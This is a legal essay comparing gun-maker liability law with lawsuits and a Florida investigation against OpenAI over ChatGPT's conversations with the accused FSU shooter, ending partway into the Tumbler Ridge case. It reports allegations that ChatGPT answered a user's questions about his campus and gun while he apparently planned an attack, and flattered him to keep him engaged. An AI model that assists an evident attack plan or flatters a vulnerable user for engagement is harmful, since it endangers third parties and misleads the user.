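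The law spares gun makers for a mix of reasons. Some come from ordinary negligence law and some from the law on accomplices, both of which also apply to other businesses. The rest come from the statute, which protects only the gun trade. The slogan that people kill people oversimplifies this by suggesting that the law spares gun makers because they don't cause shootings.

### Suits before 2005

In the 1990s many shooting victims and cities sued the gun industry. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors in 1998, arguing that they had created a "public nuisance" that cost the city money for police, firefighters and a hospital. New Orleans sued over gun design, arguing that the makers could have built guns that only the registered owner could fire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) describes both suits.

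*Hamilton v. Beretta* succeeded before a jury but ultimately failed. In 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers, claiming that careless distribution had fed an illegal market. Stephen Fox, who joined the suit later, had survived being shot by a friend but was permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun, which the friend had apparently bought out of the boot of a car. The jury decided that 15 of the 25 makers on trial had been careless and set damages for Fox and his mother at $4 million. Since nobody knew who had made the gun, the verdict made three makers liable according to their shares of the national handgun market (6.80% for Taurus, 6.03% for Beretta and 0.23% for American Arms), for a total of about $522,000.

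A federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed any of this. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals said no, mainly because the makers owed Fox no duty of care. Foreseeing a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it, and people generally have no duty to control what others do, even when they could. The law makes exceptions for some relationships, such as parent and child or landlord and tenant, in which the defendant is well placed to prevent the harm and only a limited group of people can sue. Gun makers had no such relationship with the thousands of people shot each year. A gun passes from the maker to a distributor, a shop and often several later owners or a thief. One original plaintiff's husband was killed with a revolver stolen in a burglary two weeks earlier.

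The judges also saw a gap in the proof of causation. The gun was a but-for cause of Fox's injury, since his friend could not have shot him without it. But Fox was suing over the makers' marketing, and he had no evidence that better marketing would have stopped his friend from getting a gun. The trial judge had put the extra risk from careless marketing at 33%. The higher court remarked that, even if Fox had been right about everything else, the makers should have paid only for the risk they added, which would have cut the $522,000 to about $172,000. A negligence claim needs evidence that the maker's carelessness made a difference, which is easily confused with evidence that the product did.

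The court left open the possibility that a gun maker might be liable for *negligent entrustment*, which means supplying a dangerous thing to someone when the supplier knows, or should know, that this person is likely to misuse it. This might cover a maker that kept selling to distributors it knew were supplying the illegal market. The same idea applies to an AI company that has been warned about a particular user. In 1998, 1.2% of dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns that the federal firearms agency traced to current dealers. But those dealers may have sold a lot of guns or had a lot stolen, and the agency did not tell manufacturers the results of its traces. The judges said that if a core of corrupt dealers came to light, that "might alter the duty equation".

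Most American courts that had considered the issue agreed with New York's, but in 2002 Ohio's highest court revived Cincinnati's suit against gun makers, so the industry could not be sure of winning later cases.

### What the 2005 Act bars

Congress removed much of that uncertainty with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The text, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition for harm that results from criminal or unlawful misuse. It also told courts to dismiss such suits that were already under way. These exceptions matter most here:

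- A victim can sue over a defect in design or manufacture that directly caused an injury while someone was using the gun as intended or in a foreseeable way.
- A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence that consists in breaking a safety law. "Seller" here means an importer, a dealer or an ammunition seller.
- A victim can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception.

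The remaining exceptions cover broken contracts and warranties, people convicted of supplying a gun for certain serious crimes, and enforcement by the federal Attorney General.

The exception for defects does not help victims when someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, because courts must then treat that act as "the sole proximate cause" of the harm. Suppose a maker leaves out a cheap lock that would have stopped a thief from firing a stolen pistol, and the thief kills someone with it. The missing lock is a but-for cause of the death, and without the Act a jury might have found that it was a proximate cause too. The Act prevents that finding whatever the facts of the case, so the family's defect claim fails. Although Congress wrote the rule in terms of causation, it was deciding who should pay.

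Members of Congress disagreed about whether the 2005 bill shielding gun makers from lawsuits would change existing law. Senator Larry Craig, the bill's sponsor, said that the suits defied common sense and fairness. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that companies are generally liable for their own negligence even when someone else is also liable, and that the bill gave gun makers an immunity "no other industry in America has today". Earlier court decisions give both senators some support. Most courts had rejected the suits, but usually after examining the evidence or the state's own law. An amendment by Senator Carl Levin would have kept gun companies liable for recklessness and gross negligence. Earlier versions of the bill included it but the final one did not, so a maker can now be grossly careless about where its guns go and still be immune if none of the exceptions applies.

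Members have introduced bills to repeal all or part of the Act in every Congress since 2013. A June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Curtis's office, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would instead strengthen the immunity and have courts dismiss pending suits.

### The Sandy Hook families and Remington's advertising

In December 2012, a 20-year-old man killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. He used a Bushmaster rifle, made by Remington, that his mother had bought two years earlier. The families of nine victims sued Remington, the rifle's distributor and the shop that sold it.

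In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*, Justice Palmer (2019), writing for the Connecticut Supreme Court, rejected the families' broader theory that any sale of a military-style rifle to civilians was negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment requires that a supplier have a specific reason to distrust the person it directly supplies, and the families had alleged no such reason to distrust the distributor, the shop or the killer's mother.

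The families' narrower theory was that Remington's advertising promoted the rifle for attacks on personal enemies, which would break a Connecticut law against unfair trade practices. One Bushmaster advertisement read, "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." The families said that the killer had dreamed of joining an elite army unit and was especially open to such marketing, and that he chose this rifle over less lethal weapons in the house partly for its military image. They argued that without the marketing he would have killed fewer people, if he had attacked at all.

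The court voted 4–3 to let this claim go ahead under the predicate exception. It noted that the Act's findings refer to harm "solely caused by others", and a company that encourages crime through its advertising has arguably caused some of the harm itself. NSSF (2019), the gun industry's trade association, sided with the dissenting chief justice, who thought the majority had stretched the exception too far. Federal appeals courts had read the exception more narrowly in earlier cases, though they had not confined it to laws that explicitly mention guns.

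The families' case never went to trial. The court had to assume their allegations were true because it was deciding only whether the suit could proceed. In February 2022 the families settled for $73 million. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2022), Remington's four insurers agreed to pay all the coverage available; the company had gone bankrupt twice. The settlement is evidence that a gun maker's insurers may pay a great deal to end a suit, but no court found that the advertisements influenced the killer. That would have been hard to prove, especially as his mother had bought the rifle.

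### Why Mexico lost

Mexico relied on the same exception but made a different argument. In 2021 its government sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over the guns that reach its drug cartels. Because the Act rules out an ordinary negligence claim, Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. A trial judge dismissed the suit, an appeals court revived it, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ended it. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints most of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion.

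Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. She relied largely on an earlier case about social media to decide whether that knowledge made the manufacturers accomplices.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS member in a Turkish nightclub sued several social-media companies for aiding terrorism. The companies allegedly knew that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and failed to remove its accounts. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the court ruled that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies won because they had treated ISIS like any of their billion-plus other users and had not encouraged or advised it.

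The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that under the Court's test, a weaker showing of knowledge calls for a stronger showing of help, and vice versa. Someone who knows exactly which murder a friend is planning may become an accomplice by lending him a car, but a seller who knows only that a few of his thousands of customers are criminals would have to do much more for them.

Kagan's example of doing more was a mail-order pharmacy that the Court ruled against in 1943. It sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than an ordinary practice needs, gave him special discounts on the largest orders, and kept doing so after the authorities warned it about lawbreaking doctors. The pharmacy had a stake in one man's crimes and worked to increase it. Mexico itself alleged that the gun makers sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms.

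Equal terms matter because an accomplice has to want the crime to succeed. A merchant who sells to everyone at the same price behaves as he would if all his customers were honest, so his sales are no evidence that he wants anybody to break the law. The gun makers argued that if such sales were enough, the makers of kitchen knives, baseball bats and sports cars would be accomplices too. One could object that a company may welcome the extra sales and avoid finding out where they come from. Mexico complained that the manufacturers could have policed their dealers and chose not to. Kagan replied that failing to stop someone else's crime rarely counts as aiding it. That answers the charge of complicity, but whether the failure was careless is a separate question for negligence law.

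Mexico's suit also had a factual weakness. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico did not name the dealers it had in mind. Kagan also accepted that the rifles with Spanish names that cartel members allegedly coveted might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans too.

The Supreme Court found it unnecessary to decide whether the companies' sales were a proximate cause of the violence in Mexico, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes. The appeals court had thought that the cartels' crimes did not automatically break the causal chain. If they did, the predicate exception could never apply, since it exists for cases in which a third person misuses the gun. Mexico's defeat is therefore not a Supreme Court ruling that gun makers don't cause shootings.

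### What an AI developer can borrow

The 2005 Act covers firearms, ammunition and their parts, so it doesn't protect AI developers, who would need a separate statute to get the same immunity. The argument that "you can't sue a gun maker, so you shouldn't be able to sue OpenAI" is therefore based on a vote in Congress, not on a finding about what causes shootings.

Some could still argue that lawmakers should give AI companies the same protection. The Act's findings list several reasons for it. One is the constitutional right to bear arms, which has nothing to do with chatbots. Another is that governments already regulate guns heavily, and how far that is true of AI depends on the rules in force. The reason that applies most easily to AI is that it is unfair to make a lawful business pay for crimes that others commit with a product that works as intended. But plaintiffs in AI cases often deny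 that the product worked as intended.

The law on accomplices is more useful to developers. *Taamneh* was already about online services, and Justice Clarence Thomas based the ruling on the common-law tradition, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* points out. A developer can argue that it knew only that some users would be violent and that it offered all users the same service. But the social-media companies won partly because they had not advised ISIS, whereas a chatbot answers each user's questions.

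An AI company that defeated a claim of complicity could still face claims that it was careless or that its product was defective. Mexico had to show that the gun makers were accomplices because the Act had taken away its negligence claim. People who sue an AI company do not face that obstacle. The company may answer with the reasoning of *Hamilton*, but then it has to show that it too had no special relationship with the victim, that a long chain of other parties separated them, and that it could not realistically have prevented the harm.

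### The gun maker's answers to the seven questions

The table gives the usual answers when someone uses a company's gun in a crime. The last column lists facts that would change the comparison.

| Question | Usual answer for a gun maker | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the harm have happened anyway? | Often unclear; the criminal might have found another gun | Proof that a particular careless sale armed him |
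| 2. Did a free and informed act come between? | Yes, the shooter's, and often other people's before it | A young child or a confused person fires the gun |
| 3. What did the maker know or foresee? | That some buyers would commit crimes, but not which | A warning about a particular dealer or buyer |
| 4. Was the help general or fitted to a plan? | General: the same gun for everyone | Special terms for criminals |
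| 5. Did the maker keep control after the sale? | None over the gun, some over its distributors | A device that lets the maker disable the gun |
| 6. Does the thing change the user's judgement or will? | Usually not, though advertising might | Proof that advertising encouraged the attack |
| 7. Did it fail, or work as designed? | It worked | It goes off when dropped |

The second, third and fourth answers are the strongest reasons to excuse the maker. A stranger chose to kill, and the maker didn't know of his plan or do anything special to help it. The seventh matters because it rules out the simplest claim against a manufacturer, that its product was defective. The New York judges said that if anything was wrong with the guns, it was that "they work too well".

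The first answer is a poor excuse, because every maker could point to the others. The fifth helps gun makers less than it seems to, because they can set conditions for their distributors. Fox's side proposed that makers stop supplying dealers who have no proper shop or who sell at unregulated gun shows. The court objected that this would also end many lawful sales, and that nobody had shown that such dealers supplied more crime guns than others.

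These answers bear on blame, but liability can change while all seven stay the same, as it did in California. In *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (Chin, 2001), victims of a shooting sued the maker of a legal, non-defective gun for negligence, and the California Supreme Court held that a state statute barred the claim. According to *A Farewell to Arms* (2013), the legislature repealed that statute the next year in direct response, and wrote into the civil code that gun makers must use ordinary care in design, distribution and marketing. A federal appeals court later held that the federal Act of 2005 overrode such general negligence claims, even where a state had put them in its code. A company that sold the same pistol in the same way throughout was protected from such claims in 2001, exposed to them in 2003 and protected again in 2006.

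## The Florida State University shooting: tool, library or accomplice

ChatGPT allegedly had hundreds of conversations with the man accused of the shooting at Florida State University (FSU), whereas a gun maker never hears from the person who fires its gun. People who call OpenAI an accomplice think this difference is decisive. OpenAI's defenders reply that a chatbot that answers factual questions is still only a tool, or a sort of library.

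### The attack and the chat logs

On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire in and around Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee. He killed Tiru Chabba, a catering executive who was visiting the campus, and Robert Morales, the campus dining director. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, with two murders and several attempted murders, and intend to seek the death penalty. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, counts five wounded in her lawsuit, while Schneider (2026) counts six in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*.

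According to Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which describes chat logs that Florida police had obtained, Ikner used ChatGPT for months, including for homework, exercise plans and dating advice. He wrote that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied. He asked about Nazism, suicide and earlier school shootings, and he uploaded photographs of guns. Bearing Arms' *Can AI Be an Accessory to Murder?* describes messages, obtained by The New York Times, in which he asked on the day of the attack how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and when the student union was busiest. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) reports that his last question was about his shotgun.

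The complaint presents one side's selection of the evidence, and its quotations don't support some of its claims. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" the man's delusions and helped convince him that change can require violence. But the replies about shootings that she quotes are matter-of-fact, and none urges him to do anything. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" that anyone could find in public sources, and that it encouraged nothing illegal. The rest of the logs may support either side.

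### The cases so far

Florida is pursuing OpenAI through a criminal investigation and a civil suit. Attorney General James Uthmeier opened the criminal investigation in April 2026. As part of it, the state has demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten people and on cooperation with the police, along with lists of its managers and staff. Uthmeier later added a second case, in which a man accused of killing two University of South Florida students had also asked ChatGPT questions.

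The state's civil suit, filed on 1 June, covers much more than the shooting. It accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The marketing claim resembles the one the Sandy Hook families brought against Remington, and it doesn't require proof that OpenAI knew about anyone's plan.

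OpenAI moved the state's suit to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back because the federal court had no jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The ruling did not address blame. Later that month, Uthmeier asked for an order to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026).

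Victims are suing separately. Joshi filed her suit in federal court on 10 May, and in August Reese Gourley, a student the gunman shot, filed another that seeks punitive damages, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and, Law360 reports, that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. News outlets had reported no ruling on OpenAI's request by early December 2026.

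Outside the courthouse, one of the family's lawyers called ChatGPT the accused man's "co-conspirator". The suit makes more modest claims. News From The States lists negligence, gross negligence and defective design against OpenAI, and battery against Ikner. Joshi could win any of the claims against OpenAI without proving that anyone there conspired with Ikner.

### Three comparisons

The table applies the seven questions to three source cases and to OpenAI. Its last column relies on allegations that no court has tested.

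| Question | Gun maker | Library | Human accomplice | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the harm have happened anyway? | Often unclear | Usually | Perhaps, but that doesn't excuse him | Probably, unless an alarm had stopped it |
| 2. Did a free and informed act come between? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but he still answers for helping | Yes, unless delusions had clouded the gunman's judgement |
| 3. What did the maker or helper know? | That some buyers would commit crimes | That some readers would misuse books | The plan | ChatGPT received the messages, but apparently no employee read them |
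| 4. Was the help general or fitted to a plan? | General | General | Fitted | Some of each |
| 5. Was there control afterwards? | Almost none | It can refuse the next loan | He can stop helping or call the police | It could refuse, alert a reviewer or close the account |
| 6. Did it change the user's judgement or will? | Usually not | Rarely | Sometimes, if he eggs the killer on | Joshi alleges it and OpenAI denies it |
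| 7. Did it fail, or work as designed? | It worked | It worked | Does not apply | In dispute |

No other column matches OpenAI's all the way down, so each comparison depends on which rows matter most.

### A tool like a gun or a car

Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, told Central Florida Public Media that she would not hold ChatGPT responsible for a crime by a user who breaks its terms, just as she would not hold a car maker responsible for manslaughter with a car. This is a sensible answer to the second question, because the shooter chose to kill people and OpenAI offers the same service to millions who use it without killing anyone.

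The comparison fails because OpenAI can learn more about its users' reasons than a car or gun maker can, and can do more in response. Cars and guns receive no information about why their owners use them. A car maker would be in OpenAI's position only if drivers told the car where they were going and why, and the maker could make the car refuse some trips. That maker might still be blameless, because drivers could lie or reveal too little. But it couldn't argue, as a gun maker can, that it had no way to intervene after the sale.

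Joshi needs the tool comparison too, because she wants the court to treat ChatGPT as a defective product. She argues that it is a product because every copy is the same and OpenAI does not customise them, and that it helped the gunman by giving him "particularized information". Both claims can be true, since identical software gives different answers to different people. Whether the help fitted his plan depends on the answers he received. Some were answers anyone might receive, but others concerned his own campus and the guns in his photographs.

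The FSU case also involves an actual gun, which was much more clearly a but-for cause of the deaths than anything ChatGPT wrote. Investigators say it was the former service weapon of Ikner's stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. Joshi is not suing the gun's manufacturer, but the federal Act of 2005 would probably have blocked such a suit, so her choice of defendant is weak evidence of who contributed most to her husband's death.

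### A library or a search engine

Elizabeth Nolan Brown's defence of OpenAI in Reason magazine argues that the information was public and that the attack would have happened without it. Joshi's own account gives the second claim some support. She alleges that ChatGPT explained the shotgun to the gunman just before the attack, but the shotgun failed to fire and he used a handgun instead. Unless those last answers emboldened him, it's hard to see how they contributed to the deaths. A student could also have guessed when his own student union would be busy.

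But Brown compares what happened with a world in which ChatGPT refuses to answer, while Joshi also considers one in which it alerts somebody. She complains that OpenAI failed to build a product that would tell a human being when the police might need to investigate. The man could have found the same information elsewhere, but that doesn't answer her complaint that ChatGPT didn't alert anyone.

Joshi would still have to show that an alarm would have worked. She alleges that the gunman was using ChatGPT after he reached the campus at about 11:00, and that he began the attack at about 11:57. An alarm then would have left less than an hour for a reviewer to read the messages and for the police to take them seriously and find him. An earlier alarm would have allowed more time but would have been based on weaker evidence. According to CyberScoop, the suit calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition "a substantial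 factor in causing the harm". That may be right, but she has to prove it separately for ChatGPT's answers and for the failure to raise an alarm.

Brown's other claim is that the information was public. That is part of why we excuse a librarian who lends the same books to everybody, but the excuse also depends on her not knowing what a reader intends. Suppose a man asks her how the country would react to a shooting at this university, then comes back to ask when the student union is busiest, and then how to work his shotgun. The answers may all be in books on her shelves, but she can no longer say that she had no idea what he intended.

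Brown anticipates this by doubting that the man asked his questions together or that ChatGPT remembered the earlier ones. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Joshi says that a few days before the shooting, ChatGPT mentioned the man's recent conversion to Christianity, which he had told it about earlier. And if the Times's account is right, he asked about a shooting at FSU and about the student union on the same day. Neither shows that ChatGPT had all the alarming messages available at once, but the full logs might show whether it did.

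A search engine is a better comparison for OpenAI than a library, because it too answers strangers instantly and can keep a record of what they ask. If the accused man had typed all his questions into a search engine, few people would want to charge the search company with murder. Anyone who blames OpenAI therefore has to identify a relevant difference between OpenAI and the search company.

One difference is that ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas a search engine traditionally points to pages that other people wrote. This could matter in court because Section 230, a federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Joshi argues that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT because OpenAI is responsible for creating the answers. The difference matters less for blame, because a fact is equally useful to a killer whoever phrased it.

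Other differences bear more directly on blame. A chatbot can hold a conversation that gradually reveals a plan, and it can win a lonely person's trust. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT flattered the man and asked follow-up questions to keep him talking, because OpenAI had designed it to hold users' attention. If that influenced his decision to attack, the search-engine comparison fails on the sixth question. The comparison still holds if it only made him use ChatGPT more, but the extra use also gave OpenAI's software more chances to detect what he was planning.

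Brown also places the suit in a long line of misplaced blame for violence, first on television, then on video games and then on social media. That history is a good reason to distrust the claim that ChatGPT turned someone into a killer. It is less relevant to the failure to raise an alarm, because a television programme can't receive a message from a viewer planning an attack.

### Free speech and the murder manual

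The free-speech defence is a legal version of the library comparison. Tone (2026) sets it out in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. When a court awards damages for something a person published, it uses state power to punish speech, so the First Amendment limits what the court can do, even when one private citizen sues another.

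Tone's main example is a suit over *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In 1988 two people relied on the book to pick mushrooms, ate some that it wrongly described as safe, and needed liver transplants. An appeals court ruled against them. It reasoned that the paper and binding of a book are a product but the ideas in it are not, and that the publisher had no duty to check the ideas. If publishers had to pay whenever a reader was harmed, they would avoid useful subjects. Tone thinks the danger is greater with AI, because a developer can't read every answer in advance and would have to block whole topics.

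OpenAI's defenders can't easily combine the library comparison with the tool comparison. If ChatGPT is like a gun or a car, the law on defective products applies to it as usual. If it is like an encyclopedia, that law mostly doesn't apply, but then its answers are something a company published. A lawyer may argue both as alternatives, but someone who wants to know whether OpenAI is to blame has to decide which comparison is closer for the particular complaint.

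Tone's second analogy is advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, because an adult in his right mind can decide for himself how to respond to them.

The people who ate the mushrooms and the man who jumped had chosen to rely on what somebody told them, but Chabba had made no such choice, so "buyer beware" is no answer to his widow. This makes the mushroom case a weaker precedent than it first appears, but it doesn't defeat the whole defence. Tone also cites a court that rejected claims against video game makers over the Columbine school shooting, whose victims hadn't chosen anything either.

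Tone accepts that free speech protection has limits. If a man tells a stranger which bank he plans to rob, and the stranger coaches him through the robbery and suggests where to hide the money, the First Amendment doesn't protect the advice. Courts have also let people sue a magazine over a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder, and a publisher over a manual for hit men.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a murder manual called *Hit Man*. A hired killer had followed its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting, and a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. For the purposes of its motion for summary judgment, the publisher had conceded that it intended the book to help murderers. The judges thought the book's declared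 purpose was evidence of that intent even without the concession. The publisher later settled, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

The outcome in *Rice* depended heavily on the publisher's intent. That limits how far the case refutes the argument that information is innocent just because anyone can get it, even though *Hit Man* was on sale to the public. A manual that teaches people to commit murder for money has an obvious purpose, whereas ChatGPT answers questions about nearly everything, and OpenAI is much further than Paladin from wanting a murder. On question four, however, OpenAI is closer to the murderer than Paladin was, because ChatGPT could respond to what this man asked about his own campus, while *Hit Man* gave every reader the same instructions.

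Paladin could also see the danger in its own text, whereas ChatGPT's answers look fairly harmless on their own and the warning signs are in what the user wrote. This affects how far free speech can protect OpenAI. If ChatGPT had refused all of the man's questions about guns and shootings, and OpenAI had done nothing else, Joshi could still complain that nobody raised the alarm, but there would be no offending answer for the First Amendment to protect.

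Tone mentions a case that OpenAI might cite in reply. A family sued Netflix over a daughter's suicide and tried to avoid the First Amendment by blaming the company's recommendation algorithm and its failure to warn. The court answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim." That seems right about Netflix, where the content was the supposed danger, but it's a weaker answer to Joshi's complaint about the missing alarm. OpenAI's better defence there is that it had no duty to warn, because American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from each other.

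In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered a similar free-speech defence when she refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. WUFT (2025) reports that she rejected the company's First Amendment argument "at least for now". *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she also allowed claims that treated the app as a product and claims that the company owed a duty of care. The ruling is encouraging for Joshi, but it doesn't bind the court hearing her case, and it concerned the user's own death.

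### If it were a person

Uthmeier's claim that prosecutors would charge a person who gave the same answers is more persuasive than it should be, because we picture the "person on the other end of that screen" as someone who has read all the messages, remembers them and understands where they are leading. The answers alone would not justify a murder charge, just as nobody would charge a receptionist who told a robber when the lobby was busiest.

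If a friend had given the gunman all of ChatGPT's answers, the friend would be in much more legal trouble, but only because of what he had worked out about the plan. Even that might not be enough to convict him. Florida's standard jury instruction on accomplices requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to be done, as well as that he helped. A jury could infer that intent if the friend understood the plan and went on helping. If he was too slow or distracted to notice the plan, he would not be guilty of murder, however useful his answers were.

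So Uthmeier's hypothetical includes the knowledge and intent that a prosecutor would have to prove. Joshi's suit makes a similar argument more carefully, alleging that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that an attack was coming. That is a negligence argument about what OpenAI's product should have detected, whereas accomplice liability requires actual knowledge.

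Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media that Uthmeier will find it hard to establish criminal liability. Uthmeier himself calls the case "uncharted". *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that in September he proposed a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. He would have less need of a new law if the existing one clearly applied, though the proposal is not an admission that existing law is inadequate, since lawmakers sometimes spell out what the law already covers.

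### What a company can know

American courts usually attribute knowledge to a company by finding an employee who learned something in the course of his work. The present evidence gives little support for doing so in the FSU case. Joshi complains that ChatGPT never flagged the conversations for human review. If she is right, that helps her argue that OpenAI was careless, but it also suggests that no employee knew about the plan.

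Some courts have added together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew large sums of cash, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, and an appeals court approved. This approach may not "connect the dots", in Joshi's phrase, in the FSU case, because each piece of the bank's knowledge was in some employee's head, whereas the pieces in the FSU case may have been only in ChatGPT's records.

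ChatGPT's own processing of the messages might count as OpenAI's knowledge. Comparing the messages to unopened letters in a company's post room is too kind to OpenAI, because its software processed and answered them. If a human employee had done that job, the company would have known what the employee knew, and it seems wrong that a company should be able to get rid of knowledge by automating the job. That is a good reason to make OpenAI pay for harm that a competent employee would have spotted, but a weaker reason to call the company a murderer, since punishment for murder usually depends on somebody's state of mind, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT has the required one.

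Intent is even harder to attribute to OpenAI. The mail-order drug company that the Supreme Court ruled against in 1943 made money from one doctor's unlawful purchases and tried to increase them. OpenAI had nothing to gain from a shooting. Joshi alleges that it put users' attention ahead of safety, which would give it a motive to keep this man talking but not to want anyone dead. The records that Uthmeier has demanded could show that managers knew the model might help violent users and released it anyway. That could support a finding of gross negligence, but it would show that managers knew of a general risk, not of this man's plan.

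### A gun-rights writer reconsiders

Cam Edwards, who writes for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, at first sided with OpenAI. He thought the people behind a chatbot should not be blamed for how it answers potential killers. He reasoned that a chatbot might advise someone on an attack but wouldn't plant the idea, and that films, books and podcasts offer plenty of similar material.

The details of the man's questions then made Edwards lean towards changing his mind. He doesn't want OpenAI to report people who ask about ammunition for self-defence, even though a few of them may be lying. But he sees a difference between asking in general why some shootings make the news and asking how many victims it would take to get *yourself* into the news. The man's questions, as published, fall somewhere between the two. According to Central Florida Public Media, he asked in general terms what it takes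 to get media coverage, and then asked about FSU.

Edwards denies that the investigation resembles suits against gun makers. He says those suits try to make companies pay for what criminals do, whereas this investigation is about "holding OpenAI responsible for its own actions". But gun makers have also been sued over their own actions. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* complained about careless distribution, and the Sandy Hook families about advertising. Edwards is right that the cases differ, but they differ because this man told OpenAI's software things that he would never have told a gun maker.

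He also moves rather quickly from one conclusion to another. The first is that explicit questions about committing a mass shooting should "at the very least" prompt a review by someone at the company. The second is that Uthmeier has good reason to look at criminal culpability. The first is easier to defend, and Brown's objection that useless reports would overwhelm the police does not defeat it.

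Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of them plan a mass shooting in a given year, and a filter catches 45 of the 50. Suppose it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. The company would have about 50,000 false alarms and 45 real ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. Sending all of them to the police would be a disaster for the reasons Brown gives. But the filter would flag only about 137 users a day, and a large company could pay its own staff to read their conversations before deciding whom to report. Volokh's worry would remain, since strangers would be reading many innocent people's conversations.

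Once an employee has read a user's messages, the company also can no longer say that it had no way of knowing what they contained. A company that wants to limit its liability might therefore prefer not to look. Courts can remove that incentive in negligence cases by asking what a reasonable review would have found, not only what the company read.

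## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: the supplier who had been warned

OpenAI's defence in Florida is that it could not have known what the gunman was planning. That defence is harder to use for the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. About eight months before the attack, OpenAI found the shooter's conversations worrying enough to ban her account, but it did not tell the police. The main complaint is that the company knew about a dangerous person and kept quiet.

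### The banned account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

*Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that a safety team then reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders vetoed this in June 2025 and only deactivated the account. She then opened another account.

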